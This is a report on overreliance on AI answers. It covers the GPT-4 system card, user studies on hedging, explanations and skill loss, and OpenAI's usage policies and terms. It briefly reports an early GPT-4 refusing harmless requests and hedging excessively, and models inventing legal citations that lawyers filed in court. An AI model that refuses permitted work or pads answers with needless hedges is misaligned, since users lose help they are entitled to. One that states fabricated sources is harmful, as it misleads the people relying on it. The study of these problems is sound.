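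With a calibration error of 0.074 on MMLU, a developer could still flag the answers with the lowest probabilities for review, and could correct the probabilities if they were off in a consistent way. But people using ChatGPT saw only text, without probabilities. The MMLU result doesn't show whether GPT-4 wrote "I'm not sure" at the right moments, or how its confidence behaved in a long answer with a dozen separate claims. In the technical report, OpenAI said that GPT-4 could be confidently wrong and fail to double-check its work when it was likely to make a mistake. Section 2.13 does not mention the calibration result, though OpenAI calls for more research on calibration in the card's conclusion.

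### Documentation and advice to developers

OpenAI said it already used documentation and hedging language in the model's answers to mitigate overreliance. It added that reducing overreliance takes several defenses and depends especially on the developers who build products with the model. It recommended that developers give users detailed documentation of what their systems can and can't do, guidance on getting the best performance, and a reminder to evaluate outputs critically. Elsewhere in the card, it called warnings and educational material for users essential.

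Documentation works only if people read it, remember it when they are looking at an answer, and can connect a general limitation to that answer. A student who has read that "the model sometimes invents sources" still doesn't know which of five references to look up. Documentation is most useful when it is specific. A developer who has built a tool for summarizing insurance claims can test that one task and tell users where the tool fails, which is a good reason to leave part of the job to developers.

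To prevent dependency, OpenAI urged developers to be careful about how they refer to the model, to avoid implying that it is human, and to consider how changes in its style, tone or perceived personality might affect users. This advice assumes that people judge a system's reliability partly by its manner. If so, a developer could increase trust by making a product warmer without making it more accurate. The recommendations were not requirements, however, and a company that wants people to keep using its product, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT, may hesitate to advertise its faults.

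### Hedging

Hedging works only if the model expresses doubt where it is likely to be wrong and the user notices and checks. OpenAI doubted both conditions because the model did not always admit its limitations accurately, and users might pay less attention to its hedges and refusals over time. Some of OpenAI's early studies also suggested that the model's caution might itself foster overreliance, as users come to trust a system that seems careful.

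A hypothetical example shows how this could happen. A model gives 100 answers, 20 of them wrong, and a user who checks every second answer catches 10 of the errors. Now suppose the model hedges on 10 of the answers, 5 of them wrong, and the user checks only those 10. The hedges are informative, since half of the hedged answers are wrong, compared with a sixth of the rest. But the user now accepts 15 errors instead of 10, because they assume that answers without a hedge are correct.

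GPT-4 also sometimes hedged for reasons other than uncertainty. OpenAI reported that the early version hedged excessively, and that some versions tended to hedge when asked whether women should be allowed to vote. Part of its training rewarded caution on certain subjects. In a method it called rule-based reward models, OpenAI used GPT-4 as a classifier to grade answers against written rubrics, then used the grades in training. The rubric for regulated advice, such as medical or legal advice, required answers to disclaim expertise, use conditional wording such as "one might" and encourage the user to consult a professional.

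The rubric also penalized wrong answers, but it required the same cautious wording whether an answer was plainly right or a guess. This wording can usefully prompt a patient to see a doctor, but it can't help them tell a good answer from a bad one, because both include it. Users who see the same disclaimer every time may also stop reading it.

In one example in the system card, the released GPT-4 was asked for a program that calculates attractiveness from gender and race. Its response included a warning that the topic was subjective and potentially controversial, followed by the code. OpenAI commented that caveats can be insufficient to discourage unsafe use. The example concerns bias rather than factual error, but in both cases the user can either heed the warning or use the output anyway.

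### Refusals

OpenAI said it had changed the model to address both overreliance and underreliance. One change was greater "steerability", meaning that GPT-4 could infer what users wanted without elaborate prompts. OpenAI didn't explain the connection, but steerability seems most relevant to underreliance, since people may give up on a model that misunderstands them. To address overreliance, OpenAI said it had made the model stricter in refusing requests that broke its content policy and more open to requests it could safely fulfill, partly to discourage users from disregarding refusals.

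The most likely reading is that refusals work like alarms. An early version of GPT-4 refused to tell a user where to find cheap cigarettes, while the later version warned about smoking and then listed some options. If a model refuses many harmless requests, people learn to rephrase and try again, and they may do the same when it has a good reason to refuse. Refusing fewer harmless requests should make the remaining refusals more credible. Parasuraman and Riley had made the same argument about warning systems that operators learn to ignore.

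That could help with underreliance on refusals, but it is no reason to expect users to trust wrong answers less. The content policy is mainly about harm. A wrong treaty date doesn't violate it, so the model will give one however strict its refusals are. Answering more requests also creates more opportunities for error. And if users believe that the model refuses whenever it should, they may take the fact that it answered as evidence that the answer is correct. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was 82 percent less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content, but this figure measures compliance with policy, not accuracy.

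OpenAI's rubric for classifying refusals includes an option for a message in which the model explains that it doesn't know the answer and doesn't try to guess. This kind of refusal would address overreliance directly, because each time a model gave one instead of a wrong answer, there would be one less error for a user to accept. OpenAI did not report how often GPT-4 did this. In its account of the training, OpenAI describes rewards for refusing harmful requests but doesn't mention any for admitting ignorance on ordinary questions.

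## Do people trust model answers too much, and do expressions of doubt help?

In the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI made four testable claims about people. It said that fluent, detailed answers lead users to believe errors, that hedging reduces overreliance but may backfire, that users check answers less as models improve, and that dependence erodes skills. Other researchers have since run experiments on trust, hedging and learning.

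Many of these experiments used GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, or even older models. Their results are still useful evidence of how people react to a convincing wrong answer, since people probably change more slowly than models do, but they are a poor guide to how often people get such answers today.

### Detailed answers

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an August 2024 experiment on how a model's explanations affect people's reliance on its answers. The researchers gave 308 American adults hard factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, together with answers from a fictional assistant called Theta. They had prepared these answers with ChatGPT and the AI search engine Perplexity, both running GPT-4o. They varied whether the answer was right, whether it had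 an explanation and whether it listed clickable sources, and they registered their analysis plan in advance.

| What came with the answer | Agreement when it was right | Agreement when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations raised participants' agreement with wrong answers by 4.6 percentage points and with right answers by 11. Sources on their own also raised agreement with right answers, but they cut agreement with wrong ones by 10 points. Explanations also made participants more confident. When the answer was wrong and had no sources, their average confidence in their final choice was 4.92 on a seven-point scale without an explanation and 5.47 with one.

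The explanations therefore increased overreliance but also made participants slightly more accurate. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and participants chose correctly 44.5 percent of the time with a bare answer, 47.7 percent with an explanation and 52.6 percent with sources alone. If people agreed at the same rates with a model that was right 90 percent of the time, they would choose correctly 62.7 percent of the time with a bare answer, 72.1 percent with an explanation and 69.2 percent with sources alone. A designer who looked only at the overreliance rate would remove the explanations, and users would get more questions wrong.

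The high agreement with wrong answers partly reflects the choice of questions. Kim and colleagues kept only questions that fewer than half of pilot participants answered correctly, so many people in the main experiment probably leaned toward the wrong answer before Theta gave it. That experiment had no group working without Theta, which makes it hard to separate people who followed Theta from people who already agreed with it. The comparison between answers with and without explanations is more reliable because the questions were the same.

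Some participants clearly read the explanations. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta answered yes to the question about Brazil and then gave the country's population as about 213 million out of 430 million. People relied less on these answers than on wrong answers with a consistent explanation or with none. Kim and colleagues did not add the contradictions deliberately, so those three questions may have differed in other ways. But if contradictions make readers more cautious, a model that learns to avoid them while still making mistakes will give users one less sign that an answer is wrong.

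Longer explanations also increase trust. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to read a model's explanation of its answer and estimate the probability that the answer was correct. The models were GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o. The researchers also recorded the probability each model assigned to its own answer, but did not show it to the participants.

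To compare people with models, Steyvers and colleagues calculated how often a randomly chosen right answer received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 on this measure and perfect judgment gives 1. The models' probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78, and the participants scored about 0.59 or 0.60. Very little of the information in those probabilities about which answers were doubtful reached the participants.

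In another experiment, the same team varied the length of the explanation. Participants were more confident in long explanations than in short ones, and least confident in bare statements of about nine words. But they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones with the long explanations (a score of 0.54) than with the bare statements (0.57). The questions were deliberately difficult, and the models got only 50 to 63 percent of them right, so participants would probably have been less overconfident with everyday questions. Even so, the result supports OpenAI's concern that people take more detail as a sign of accuracy.

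### Hedges

People are much more likely to rely on a model's answer when it is worded with certainty. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people would rely on an answer introduced by a particular phrase. The rate was 4 percent for "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52 percent for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 92 percent for "I'm completely sure it's". The reported rates are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgments per phrase. With so few judgments, small differences between phrases mean little, but the difference between doubt and certainty is much too large to be due to chance.

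Whether such phrases help depends on which answers the model attaches them to. Suppose 20 of a model's 100 answers are wrong, and people accept 92 percent of answers when the model expresses complete certainty and 4 percent when it expresses doubt. If the model expresses doubt about half of its answers at random, people will accept 48 percent of the wrong answers and 48 percent of the right ones. Overreliance falls by almost half compared with a model that always expresses certainty, but people also reject most of the right answers. If the model expresses doubt about only the 20 wrong answers, people will accept 4 percent of those and 92 percent of the right ones.

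Steyvers and colleagues estimated what a real model could achieve between those extremes. They had prompted the models to begin their explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", regardless of the model's actual confidence, and they kept only the ratings for which the wording happened to match the model's internal probability. In this subset, participants' confidence was closer to the models' true accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones than people who had read the models' ordinary explanations.

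But their own answers did not become more accurate. In the multiple-choice tests, participants also answered each question themselves, and 82 percent of the time they chose the model's answer. When they chose a different one, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model was right on 39 percent of those questions. Most participants had no expertise in the subjects and were working from the model's explanation and their own knowledge, so learning that an answer was doubtful didn't help them find a better one. A user who can open a textbook or call a colleague might gain more from the same hedge, because they would know when to check.

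The matching also required access to the model's probabilities, and the researchers simulated it from existing ratings without showing matched hedges to a new group. A model that has to express its confidence in words may do worse. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) found that recent models were still overconfident on average, and more so on hard tasks, so hedges would be missing from many of the answers that most need them. Kim and colleagues also reviewed earlier work on highlighted passages and verbal hedges, and reported that only some ways of signaling uncertainty had helped people rely on models appropriately.

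OpenAI had also suggested that caution might backfire by making a model seem careful and therefore trustworthy. The evidence for this is thin. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, collected 378 ratings from 52 people who read short texts on finance, medicine and AI, with or without a disclaimer. One respondent wrote that the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limits and increased their confidence. A few comments like this match the reaction OpenAI described, but they can't show how common it is.

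Todkar's measurements don't help much either. On average, people who saw no disclaimer rated its influence on them at 3.12 out of 5, and people who saw one gave ratings between 3.23 and 3.40, depending on where it appeared. Because people gave similar ratings even when there was no disclaimer, the scale probably measures something other than the disclaimer's influence. The disclaimer's position had no significant effect. The study also didn't test whether disclaimers led people to accept false statements, so the high trust it recorded may have been reasonable.

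### Warnings that people see every day

OpenAI's other worry about hedges was that users would pay them less attention over time. An experiment that lasts 15 minutes can't test this. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) provides a way to describe the missing quantity:

effect after repeated exposure = immediate effect + habituation effect

Most experiments on hedging estimate only its effect on new users, which may change with repeated exposure. Suppose a warning leads new users to accept 10 fewer errors in every 100, but people who have seen it daily for a month accept only 4 fewer. The habituation effect is then a loss of 6. It could also be positive, because people may learn from experience when the tool is right and follow it more selectively.

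Research on computer security gives some reason to expect that expressions of doubt will have less effect as people see them repeatedly. *Safety Nudges* (2026), which tested warnings that a browser extension displayed inside ChatGPT and Claude conversations, cites earlier findings that people notice repeated security warnings less and obey them less often. The study could not settle whether the same happens with chatbots. All participants used the chatbots first without the warnings and then with them, so the study can't fully separate the effect of the warnings from other changes over time. The researchers concluded that longer trials in ordinary use are needed to learn whether people keep paying attention once the tool is no longer new.

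Todkar interpreted the weak effect of top banners as a sign that people had grown used to them. But the study did not follow anyone over repeated use, and texts about AI got almost the same ratings with a banner as with no disclaimer. People could plausibly grow used to a model's hedges, as they do to security warnings, but none of these studies measured this.

### Checking

None of these experiments tested whether better models make people check less, which would require giving some people a weaker model and others a stronger one, then comparing how often each group checked. The closest evidence comes from Kim and colleagues, who attached sources to some of Theta's answers. Participants clicked on a source between 22 and 28 percent of the time. When answers came without an explanation, they clicked 28.2 percent of the time when Theta was right and 27.9 percent when it was wrong, so they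 did not check wrong answers more often.

More complete answers made people less inclined to ask questions. When Theta gave a wrong answer alone, participants said they would ask a follow-up question 65.3 percent of the time. With an explanation, that fell to 27.6 percent. This gives some support to OpenAI's reasoning, because newer models often write fuller answers. But participants were responding to how the answer was presented. They could not tell whether the model was more accurate, and Theta was wrong half the time in every format.

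Such an experiment also becomes harder as models improve. If 100 people each ask 20 questions, a model with a 20 percent error rate produces 400 wrong answers to study, while one with a 1 percent error rate produces 20. Researchers could plant extra errors, as Kim and colleagues in effect did by asking a model to defend wrong answers, but planted errors may be easier or harder to notice than those a strong model makes on its own.

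If people do check stronger models less, that may be sensible. Suppose that checking an answer takes two minutes and always finds the error, and that an undetected error would waste half an hour. Checking then saves time on average only if the answer has more than a 1 in 15 chance of being wrong, so it is worthwhile for a model that errs one time in five but not for one that errs one time in fifty. The calculation is very different for a drug dose, so researchers would need to know what people were using the answers for before calling the decline in checking a problem.

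### Invented citations in court

Court filings are the best public record of people failing to check AI answers they should have checked. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* collects decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, usually a citation to a case that does not exist. It also includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but unconfirmed. The database listed 2,184 cases on October 10, 2026, including 1,492 in the United States, according to Vaquill, a company that analyzed it.

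eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) put the database's total at 149 in early June 2025 and 690 in mid-December, an increase of almost three entries a day. Between mid-December and October 2026, the total grew by about five a day.

Part of the increase may come from better detection. eDiscovery Today doubted this, asking why people had not also found many more cases from 2023 and 2024. But judges and opposing lawyers who have learned to look for invented citations will mostly check current filings and have little reason to revisit closed cases, so better detection could raise the recent numbers without uncovering many old cases.

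The count also has no denominator. Charlotin notes that the database does not track all uses of AI in court filings, or all fake citations. If lawyers and litigants had used AI in 100,000 filings, 2,184 cases would be about 2 percent of them, but if they had used it in 10 million, the rate would be about 0.02 percent. If the number of filings written with AI quadruples while the number of cases doubles, the rate halves.

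The database misses invented citations that lawyers deleted before filing and those that nobody noticed, so it would not give the overreliance rate even if we knew the total number of AI-assisted filings. It also can't show whether lawyers are checking less than they did in 2023. It does show that a warning to verify outputs is not enough for everyone, even in court, where an opponent has a strong incentive to look for mistakes and anyone can look up a citation.

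### Learning with AI

OpenAI warned both that people might fail to acquire basic competence and that they might lose competence they already had. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a research review, calls the first "never-skilling" and the second "deskilling". Most experiments with language models are about learning, and most test people soon after they stop using the model.

Early results were mixed. In *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), beginners who learned to program with Codex wrote code faster and with fewer errors than a comparison group. When they later worked without it, they did about as well as the comparison group. A week later they scored slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant.

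*When AI performs, what remains?* summarizes a field experiment in which Bastani and colleagues got a different result with nearly 1,000 high-school students. Students with unrestricted access to a GPT-4 tutor had practice grades 48 percent higher than the control group's, but they scored 17 percent lower than that group on an exam without the tutor. A version of the tutor designed to guide students largely prevented this harm, according to *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026). Both experiments used models that have since been superseded, but together they suggest that the design of the help matters at least as much as whether students get help at all.

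In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar Python library with or without an assistant based on GPT-4o. They did the research at Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor. On a quiz afterward, the group with the assistant scored about 50 percent, and the group without it scored about 67 percent. The difference of 0.74 standard deviations is large, but its exact size is quite uncertain because the sample was small. The assistant did not save a significant amount of time.

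The gap was widest on debugging questions. Shen and Tamkin suggest that programmers without the assistant ran into more errors and learned by fixing them. Programmers also need debugging skills to check a model's code.

Quiz scores seem to have depended on how people used the assistant. Four participants let it write everything and finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, but scored 39 percent. Four others repeatedly asked it to find and fix their errors, took 31 minutes and scored 24 percent. Seven asked only conceptual questions, took 22 minutes and scored 65 percent. These groups are tiny. The participants also chose their own approach, so the more capable or curious programmers may have asked better questions.

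People can be strongly drawn to such tools. In the first pilot study, 35 percent of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. After the researchers gave a stricter warning, about a quarter still did.

### Giving up sooner

The largest recent experiments that found a harm are in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 1,222 people for three randomized experiments of about 15 minutes each. Participants worked on fractions or reading questions, some with a GPT-5 assistant in a sidebar. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone the same three problems. Participants could skip problems without penalty, and the researchers used skipping to measure persistence.

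| Experiment | Solved after using AI | Solved, control group | Skipped after using AI | Skipped, control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

In their original design, Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, but participants with the AI assistant could pass by copying its answers. This rule excluded 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group, which left more weak participants in the AI group. When Liu and colleagues replaced the rule with a short test before anyone used AI, the difference in solved problems shrank from 17 points to 6. It was still statistically significant, but the difference in skipping was not.

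In the improved experiment, 61 percent of the AI group reported using the assistant mainly to get answers. These participants later solved 65 percent of the problems, compared with 76 percent for those who asked for hints. As in the programming study, participants chose how to use the assistant, so the comparison doesn't prove that asking for answers caused the lower scores.

The assistant in these experiments had the correct solution to every problem in advance, so the harm occurred without anyone accepting a wrong answer from it. The experiments don't show how long the harm lasts, because participants took the test immediately after a few minutes of practice. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the effect may have faded within hours.

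### A contrary result

Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, found no such harm in a preregistered experiment of similar size. In late 2025, 1,174 adults in Argentina worked on a business problem, some of them with an assistant based on GPT-4.1, and then answered questions about the problem without help. People who had used the assistant scored no worse than people who had not. Among people with less education, those who had used it scored about 0.17 standard deviations higher than those who had not.

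Differences in the tests may explain much of the disagreement. Cruces and colleagues asked participants to identify the cause of the problem they had just worked on and to recall details of it. Someone who had read a good AI analysis could answer these questions well without having learned to analyze the next problem. Liu and colleagues gave people new problems to solve. Payment may also have mattered, since the Argentine participants could earn more by answering well, while the participants who worked on fractions got the same amount whether they solved the last three or skipped them.

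In the Argentine experiment, people who used the assistant intensively did well on the main task even if they put in little effort themselves. They did substantially better on the later questions only if they had also put in sustained work of their own. This too is a correlation, but it fits the pattern among the programmers and the people who asked for hints with fractions.

Good results with AI can also be misleading about what someone has learned. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) had people solve logic puzzles before, during and after a period in which they could ask for AI help. Performance during that period overstated how well people who used the help did alone afterwards, but understated the later performance of people who never asked, because they were still improving. A teacher or manager who sees only the work from that period could therefore rank the two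 groups in the wrong order.

### Losing an established skill

Evidence that people lose skills they already have comes mainly from medicine, and from software other than language models. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centers that had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. The researchers measured how often 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, when working without the AI. The doctors found one in 28.4 percent of these colonoscopies in the three months before the centers introduced AI, and in 22.4 percent in the three months after.

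The study compared two periods and was not a randomized trial, so the patients or the season could account for some of the fall. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarizes the objections of critics, who pointed out that the two groups of patients differed in ways that affect detection. They also noted that the number of adenomas per colonoscopy had not fallen significantly, which is hard to explain if the doctors had become worse at seeing them.

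A later trial in Norway found no loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of detection software. The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters in 28.3 percent of procedures before they used the software and 27.2 percent after they stopped. The less experienced doctors found more while using it, but kept no significant gain afterward.

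This result is reassuring but does not rule out a moderate loss. The margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3 to about 23 percent, close to the size of the fall in Poland. The two studies also counted different growths. All the Norwegian doctors went through the three phases in the same order, so other changes over the years could have hidden an effect.

The long-term evidence on language models is mostly observational. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming site, from 2018 to 2025. Signs that people were using AI in place of practice were associated with slower improvement among ordinary users, but not among those who had qualified for elite contests. The researchers had to infer AI use from practice records, and people who were losing interest may have practiced less and used more AI.

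To get better evidence, researchers would need to randomize access to AI for months and test people long after they stop using it. The problem may not always be short-lived. Liu and colleagues cite one trial by Barcaui that found lasting harm among university students who had used AI in their coursework. But *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that the largest records of AI use contain millions of observations but don't measure learning, while the experiments that do measure it have at most about a thousand participants.

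### Verdicts on the four claims

These experiments support the claim that people trust errors more when answers are detailed, at least for the 2024 models used. It is less certain that fluency has the same effect, because the researchers varied the length and content of the answers, which were all fluent.

Clear expressions of doubt make people trust a model's answers less. They improve judgment when they match the model's real uncertainty, but they don't necessarily lead to better decisions. OpenAI has suggested that hedges can increase overreliance, but the evidence for this is only anecdotal. It has also predicted that users will learn to ignore hedges, which has not been tested for chatbots.

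The claim that people check less as models improve is plausible but also untested.

The evidence on whether using AI harms people's skills is mixed, and the results depend on what people do with the model. Several randomized experiments found that people learn less or perform worse soon afterwards when AI does the work for them, while others found no harm. Nobody has yet shown that using a language model makes experts lose a skill they already had.

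## What has OpenAI asked developers and users to do?

In the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI recommended that developers document the limits of their products and remind users to check outputs. The binding rules are in OpenAI's usage policies, which require a professional or another person to take part in some high-stakes uses, and its terms of use, which require individuals to evaluate the model's output. Its guides for developers, teachers and ChatGPT users cover more situations, but almost entirely as advice. None of the documents quoted below use the word "overreliance", though many of their provisions deal with the same problem.

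### From approval to monitoring

Until October 2022, developers needed OpenAI to review and approve their products before launch, according to the changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026). They also had to register their applications until November 9, three weeks before ChatGPT came out. After that, OpenAI relied on automated and manual monitoring to find violations.

The change affects how OpenAI can check any rule about human review. When a company applied to launch a legal-advice tool, OpenAI could ask who would read the output. With monitoring, it can see that its model has drafted a will, but a lawyer would normally review the will outside OpenAI's systems.

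OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2023), dated February 15, came out a month before GPT-4 and applied to all users. They prohibited tailored legal or financial advice "without a qualified person reviewing the information". They also prohibited using the models to tell people whether they had a certain condition or how to treat one, with no exception for qualified review. OpenAI also banned using its models for high-risk government decisions.

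Developers who offered consumer products in medicine, finance, law or news also had to display a disclaimer that AI was being used and that it had limitations. All these rules were conditions of use. OpenAI could ask anyone who broke them to change their product, and could suspend or close the account for repeated or serious violations.

Law firms that advised clients on the policies quoted OpenAI's reasons for them. Mondaq's *OpenAI's ChatGPT API* quoted OpenAI as saying its models were "not fine-tuned to provide medical information", and Addleshaw Goddard quoted a similar line about legal advice. Such a reason stops applying once the company builds a product for the field, and OpenAI now sells ChatGPT for Healthcare.

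### Four versions of the rule on professional advice

OpenAI rewrote the rule in January 2024, again in its *Usage policies* (2025), which took effect on October 29, and again in the version of November 20, 2026.

| Version | Who had to comply | Condition for tailored advice |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | All users | Legal and financial: review by a qualified person. Diagnosis and treatment: prohibited |
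| January 2024 | Developers using the API | Legal, health and financial: review by a qualified professional, plus disclosure of the AI's role and limits |
| October 2025 | All users | Advice that requires a license: "appropriate involvement by a licensed professional" |
| November 2026 | People building or offering AI tools that advise others | As in 2025, and nobody may claim or imply that the AI has professional credentials |

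The 2025 wording is looser than the earlier versions. A professional who reviews advice has to read it, but "appropriate involvement" could describe a lawyer who approves a template once and never sees the letters that the software writes from it. OpenAI also stopped naming financial advice. The rule still covers financial advice that requires a license, which usually includes managing a client's investments but not helping with a household budget. The rule's scope therefore depends on local licensing law, which is unclear. The legal ethics lawyer Anthony Davis told Bloomberg Government, in *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025), that people often define the practice of law simply as what lawyers do.

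The mandatory disclaimer is missing from the 2025 and 2026 policies. It was the rule closest to the system card's advice about reminding users of a model's limits, and the only one that a person reading an AI-written answer would have seen.

In all four versions, the rule depends on the reviewer's credentials. This helps with one problem OpenAI listed in the card, which is that some users lack the expertise to spot a mistake. It does much less about experts who don't check carefully. The lawyers who filed briefs with invented cases were licensed, and a lawyer who skims such a brief and signs it has arguably complied with the rule.

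The newest restriction, on claiming credentials for the AI, is more directly about trust. Users may believe a chatbot simply because it introduces itself as a doctor, whether or not its answers are accurate.

In 2026, OpenAI also expanded a separate rule on automation. The 2025 policies had prohibited automating "high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review", in fields including education, employment, credit, medicine and law enforcement. The new version covers high-stakes "actions", which include transactions, submissions and other steps that materially affect someone's rights, safety or access to essential services. OpenAI described this as a clarification in its *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026), but it looks broader than that. An AI agent that submits a family's application for housing aid has not decided anything, but the family could miss out on the aid if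 the agent gets their income wrong.

### The rumor that ChatGPT had stopped giving advice

After the October 2025 update, people on social media claimed that ChatGPT could no longer answer medical or legal questions. Fact Crescendo's *ChatGPT Did Not Stop Giving Health or Legal Advice* (2025) rated the claim false. Karan Singhal, who leads OpenAI's work on health, replied "Not true" to the claim, and OpenAI said the model's behavior had not changed. Bloomberg Government reported in mid-November that ChatGPT still drafted contracts on request.

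The rule wasn't new that week, either. The Decoder pointed out in *ChatGPT's behavior on medical and legal topics stays the same* that older policies had contained similar provisions. The new wording had also been public for weeks, since a copy of OpenAI's *Usage policies* printed on October 3 already included it.

The people who spread the rumor had mistaken a rule about customers for a rule about the model. Usage policies govern how people may use OpenAI's services, while OpenAI shapes the model's answers through training and separate instructions. The mistake was easy to make because the 2025 policies prohibited the "provision" of tailored advice without specifying who was providing it. When a tenant asks ChatGPT about her own lease, ChatGPT rather than the tenant is arguably giving advice. OpenAI had also just merged its rules for different products into a single set for everyone, so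 the prohibition now seemed to apply to her.

The 2026 wording applies to people "building or offering AI tools that provide others with" such advice, so a tenant can ask about her lease without breaking this rule. A company that sells a lease-advice chatbot still needs a licensed professional.

Some lawyers saw the 2025 text mainly as protection for OpenAI. Brenda Leong of the law firm ZwillGen told Bloomberg Government that OpenAI wanted to shift as much responsibility as possible to the user. Oliver Roberts, a lawyer at Holtzman Vogel, doubted that this would necessarily hold up as a legal defense. He expected the rule to hurt people representing themselves in court, who would keep using ChatGPT. The later wording removes most of that concern from the usage policies, but people who represent themselves must still comply with the terms of use.

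### What individual users agree to

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), in effect since January 1, contain the broadest duty to check output. They apply to individual accounts outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. Users "must evaluate Output for accuracy and appropriateness" before using or sharing it, with human review "as appropriate". They also agree not to rely on output as their only source of factual information or as a substitute for professional advice.

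The duty to evaluate answers is the closest OpenAI has come to making overreliance a breach of contract. A user who accepts every answer unread violates the terms, even if all the answers are right. But the duty applies equally to a dinner recipe and a drug dose, and hardly anyone evaluates every recipe. The terms therefore don't help users decide how carefully to check each answer.

The terms also limit OpenAI's liability to $100 or the amount the user paid for the service over the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. This limit gives OpenAI a reason to include the advice to check outputs even if no one follows it, though the advice may still be sound.

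One clause in the terms is stricter than the usage policies. It bars individual users from using output about a person for any purpose that might affect that person legally or materially, including educational and employment decisions. The usage policies allow AI to contribute to such decisions if a human reviews them. A teacher who uses a personal account to help grade an essay could plausibly break the terms while complying with the usage policies.

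OpenAI sets a more specific standard for clinicians. According to the summary in ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Service Terms*, clinicians using ChatGPT for Healthcare must exercise independent judgment and not rely "primarily or solely" on its output. They also may not use the product to analyze medical images or genomic sequences. A doctor who follows the model's recommendation without forming her own view would fail the independent judgment requirement, though she could meet a standard that required only a professional's involvement.

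### Advice to developers

OpenAI's *Safety best practices*, a guide for developers who use its API, contains the fullest account of how to arrange human review. In the version online in August 2026, OpenAI recommends that a person review outputs before use "wherever possible", especially in high-stakes fields and for code. Reviewers should know the system's limitations and have what they need to verify its work. For example, if an application summarizes notes, reviewers should be able to open the original notes easily.

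OpenAI also asks developers to test where performance drops across the range of inputs their customers are likely to provide, and to make sure that users' expectations "are calibrated appropriately", which is close to what Lee and See meant by calibrated trust. None of these requests is a condition of access.

The general recommendation that people review outputs would be hard to make compulsory. If a customer-service tool answered 10,000 questions a day and a reviewer needed two minutes for each, the reviews would take about 333 hours, or a full working day for about 42 people. Most companies would drop the tool or tell reviewers to hurry, and hurried reviewers miss things. So it makes sense for OpenAI to require review only where errors could do serious harm.

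OpenAI could make its recommendation about original documents compulsory with much less work for developers, who would have to build the link only once. But reviewers might not use it, since the participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment seldom clicked on sources.

### Advice to teachers and ChatGPT users

Within weeks of GPT-4's release, some writers were asking for blunter public warnings. The programmer Simon Willison argued in *We need to tell people ChatGPT will lie to them* (April 2023) that new users urgently needed to understand that they could not trust tools like ChatGPT to provide facts. ChatGPT now displays a notice, which Inside Telecom's *How to Correct ChatGPT When It's Wrong* quoted in mid-2025 as "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info".

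People see the notice while they are reading an answer, which is an advantage over the terms of use. But the notice is the same for every answer, it leaves people to judge what counts as important, and they may stop noticing it over time.

OpenAI gives more detailed advice to teachers. Its *Teaching with AI*, published on August 31, 2023, warned them that the model could be wrong and that its outputs were only a starting point: "you are the expert and are in charge of the material." One teacher it featured, Geetha Venugopal in Chennai, tells her students to consider whether an answer deserves their trust and then confirm it in other sources.

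Most of these requests are optional, but teachers have a binding duty. The November 2026 version of OpenAI's *Getting started with ChatGPT as an educator* says that relying on a model for assessment decisions without a "human in the loop" violates the usage policies. OpenAI defines that human as someone who may use AI as an aid but "ultimately makes the decision using their own judgment". This is stricter than the policies' own wording, "human review". A teacher who approves 30 AI-generated grades without reading the essays has in some sense reviewed the grades but hasn't judged the work.

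For the general public, OpenAI's *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* explains that "Confidence isn't reliability" and lists typical errors, such as invented quotations and studies. The October 2026 version advises people to verify quotes, data, technical information and references, and to open the links ChatGPT cites. This is much more useful than the notice because readers learn which parts of an answer to check first, but they have to find the page. OpenAI's April 2026 guide, *Responsible and safe use of AI*, also recommends checking with a qualified expert before making important health, legal or financial decisions.

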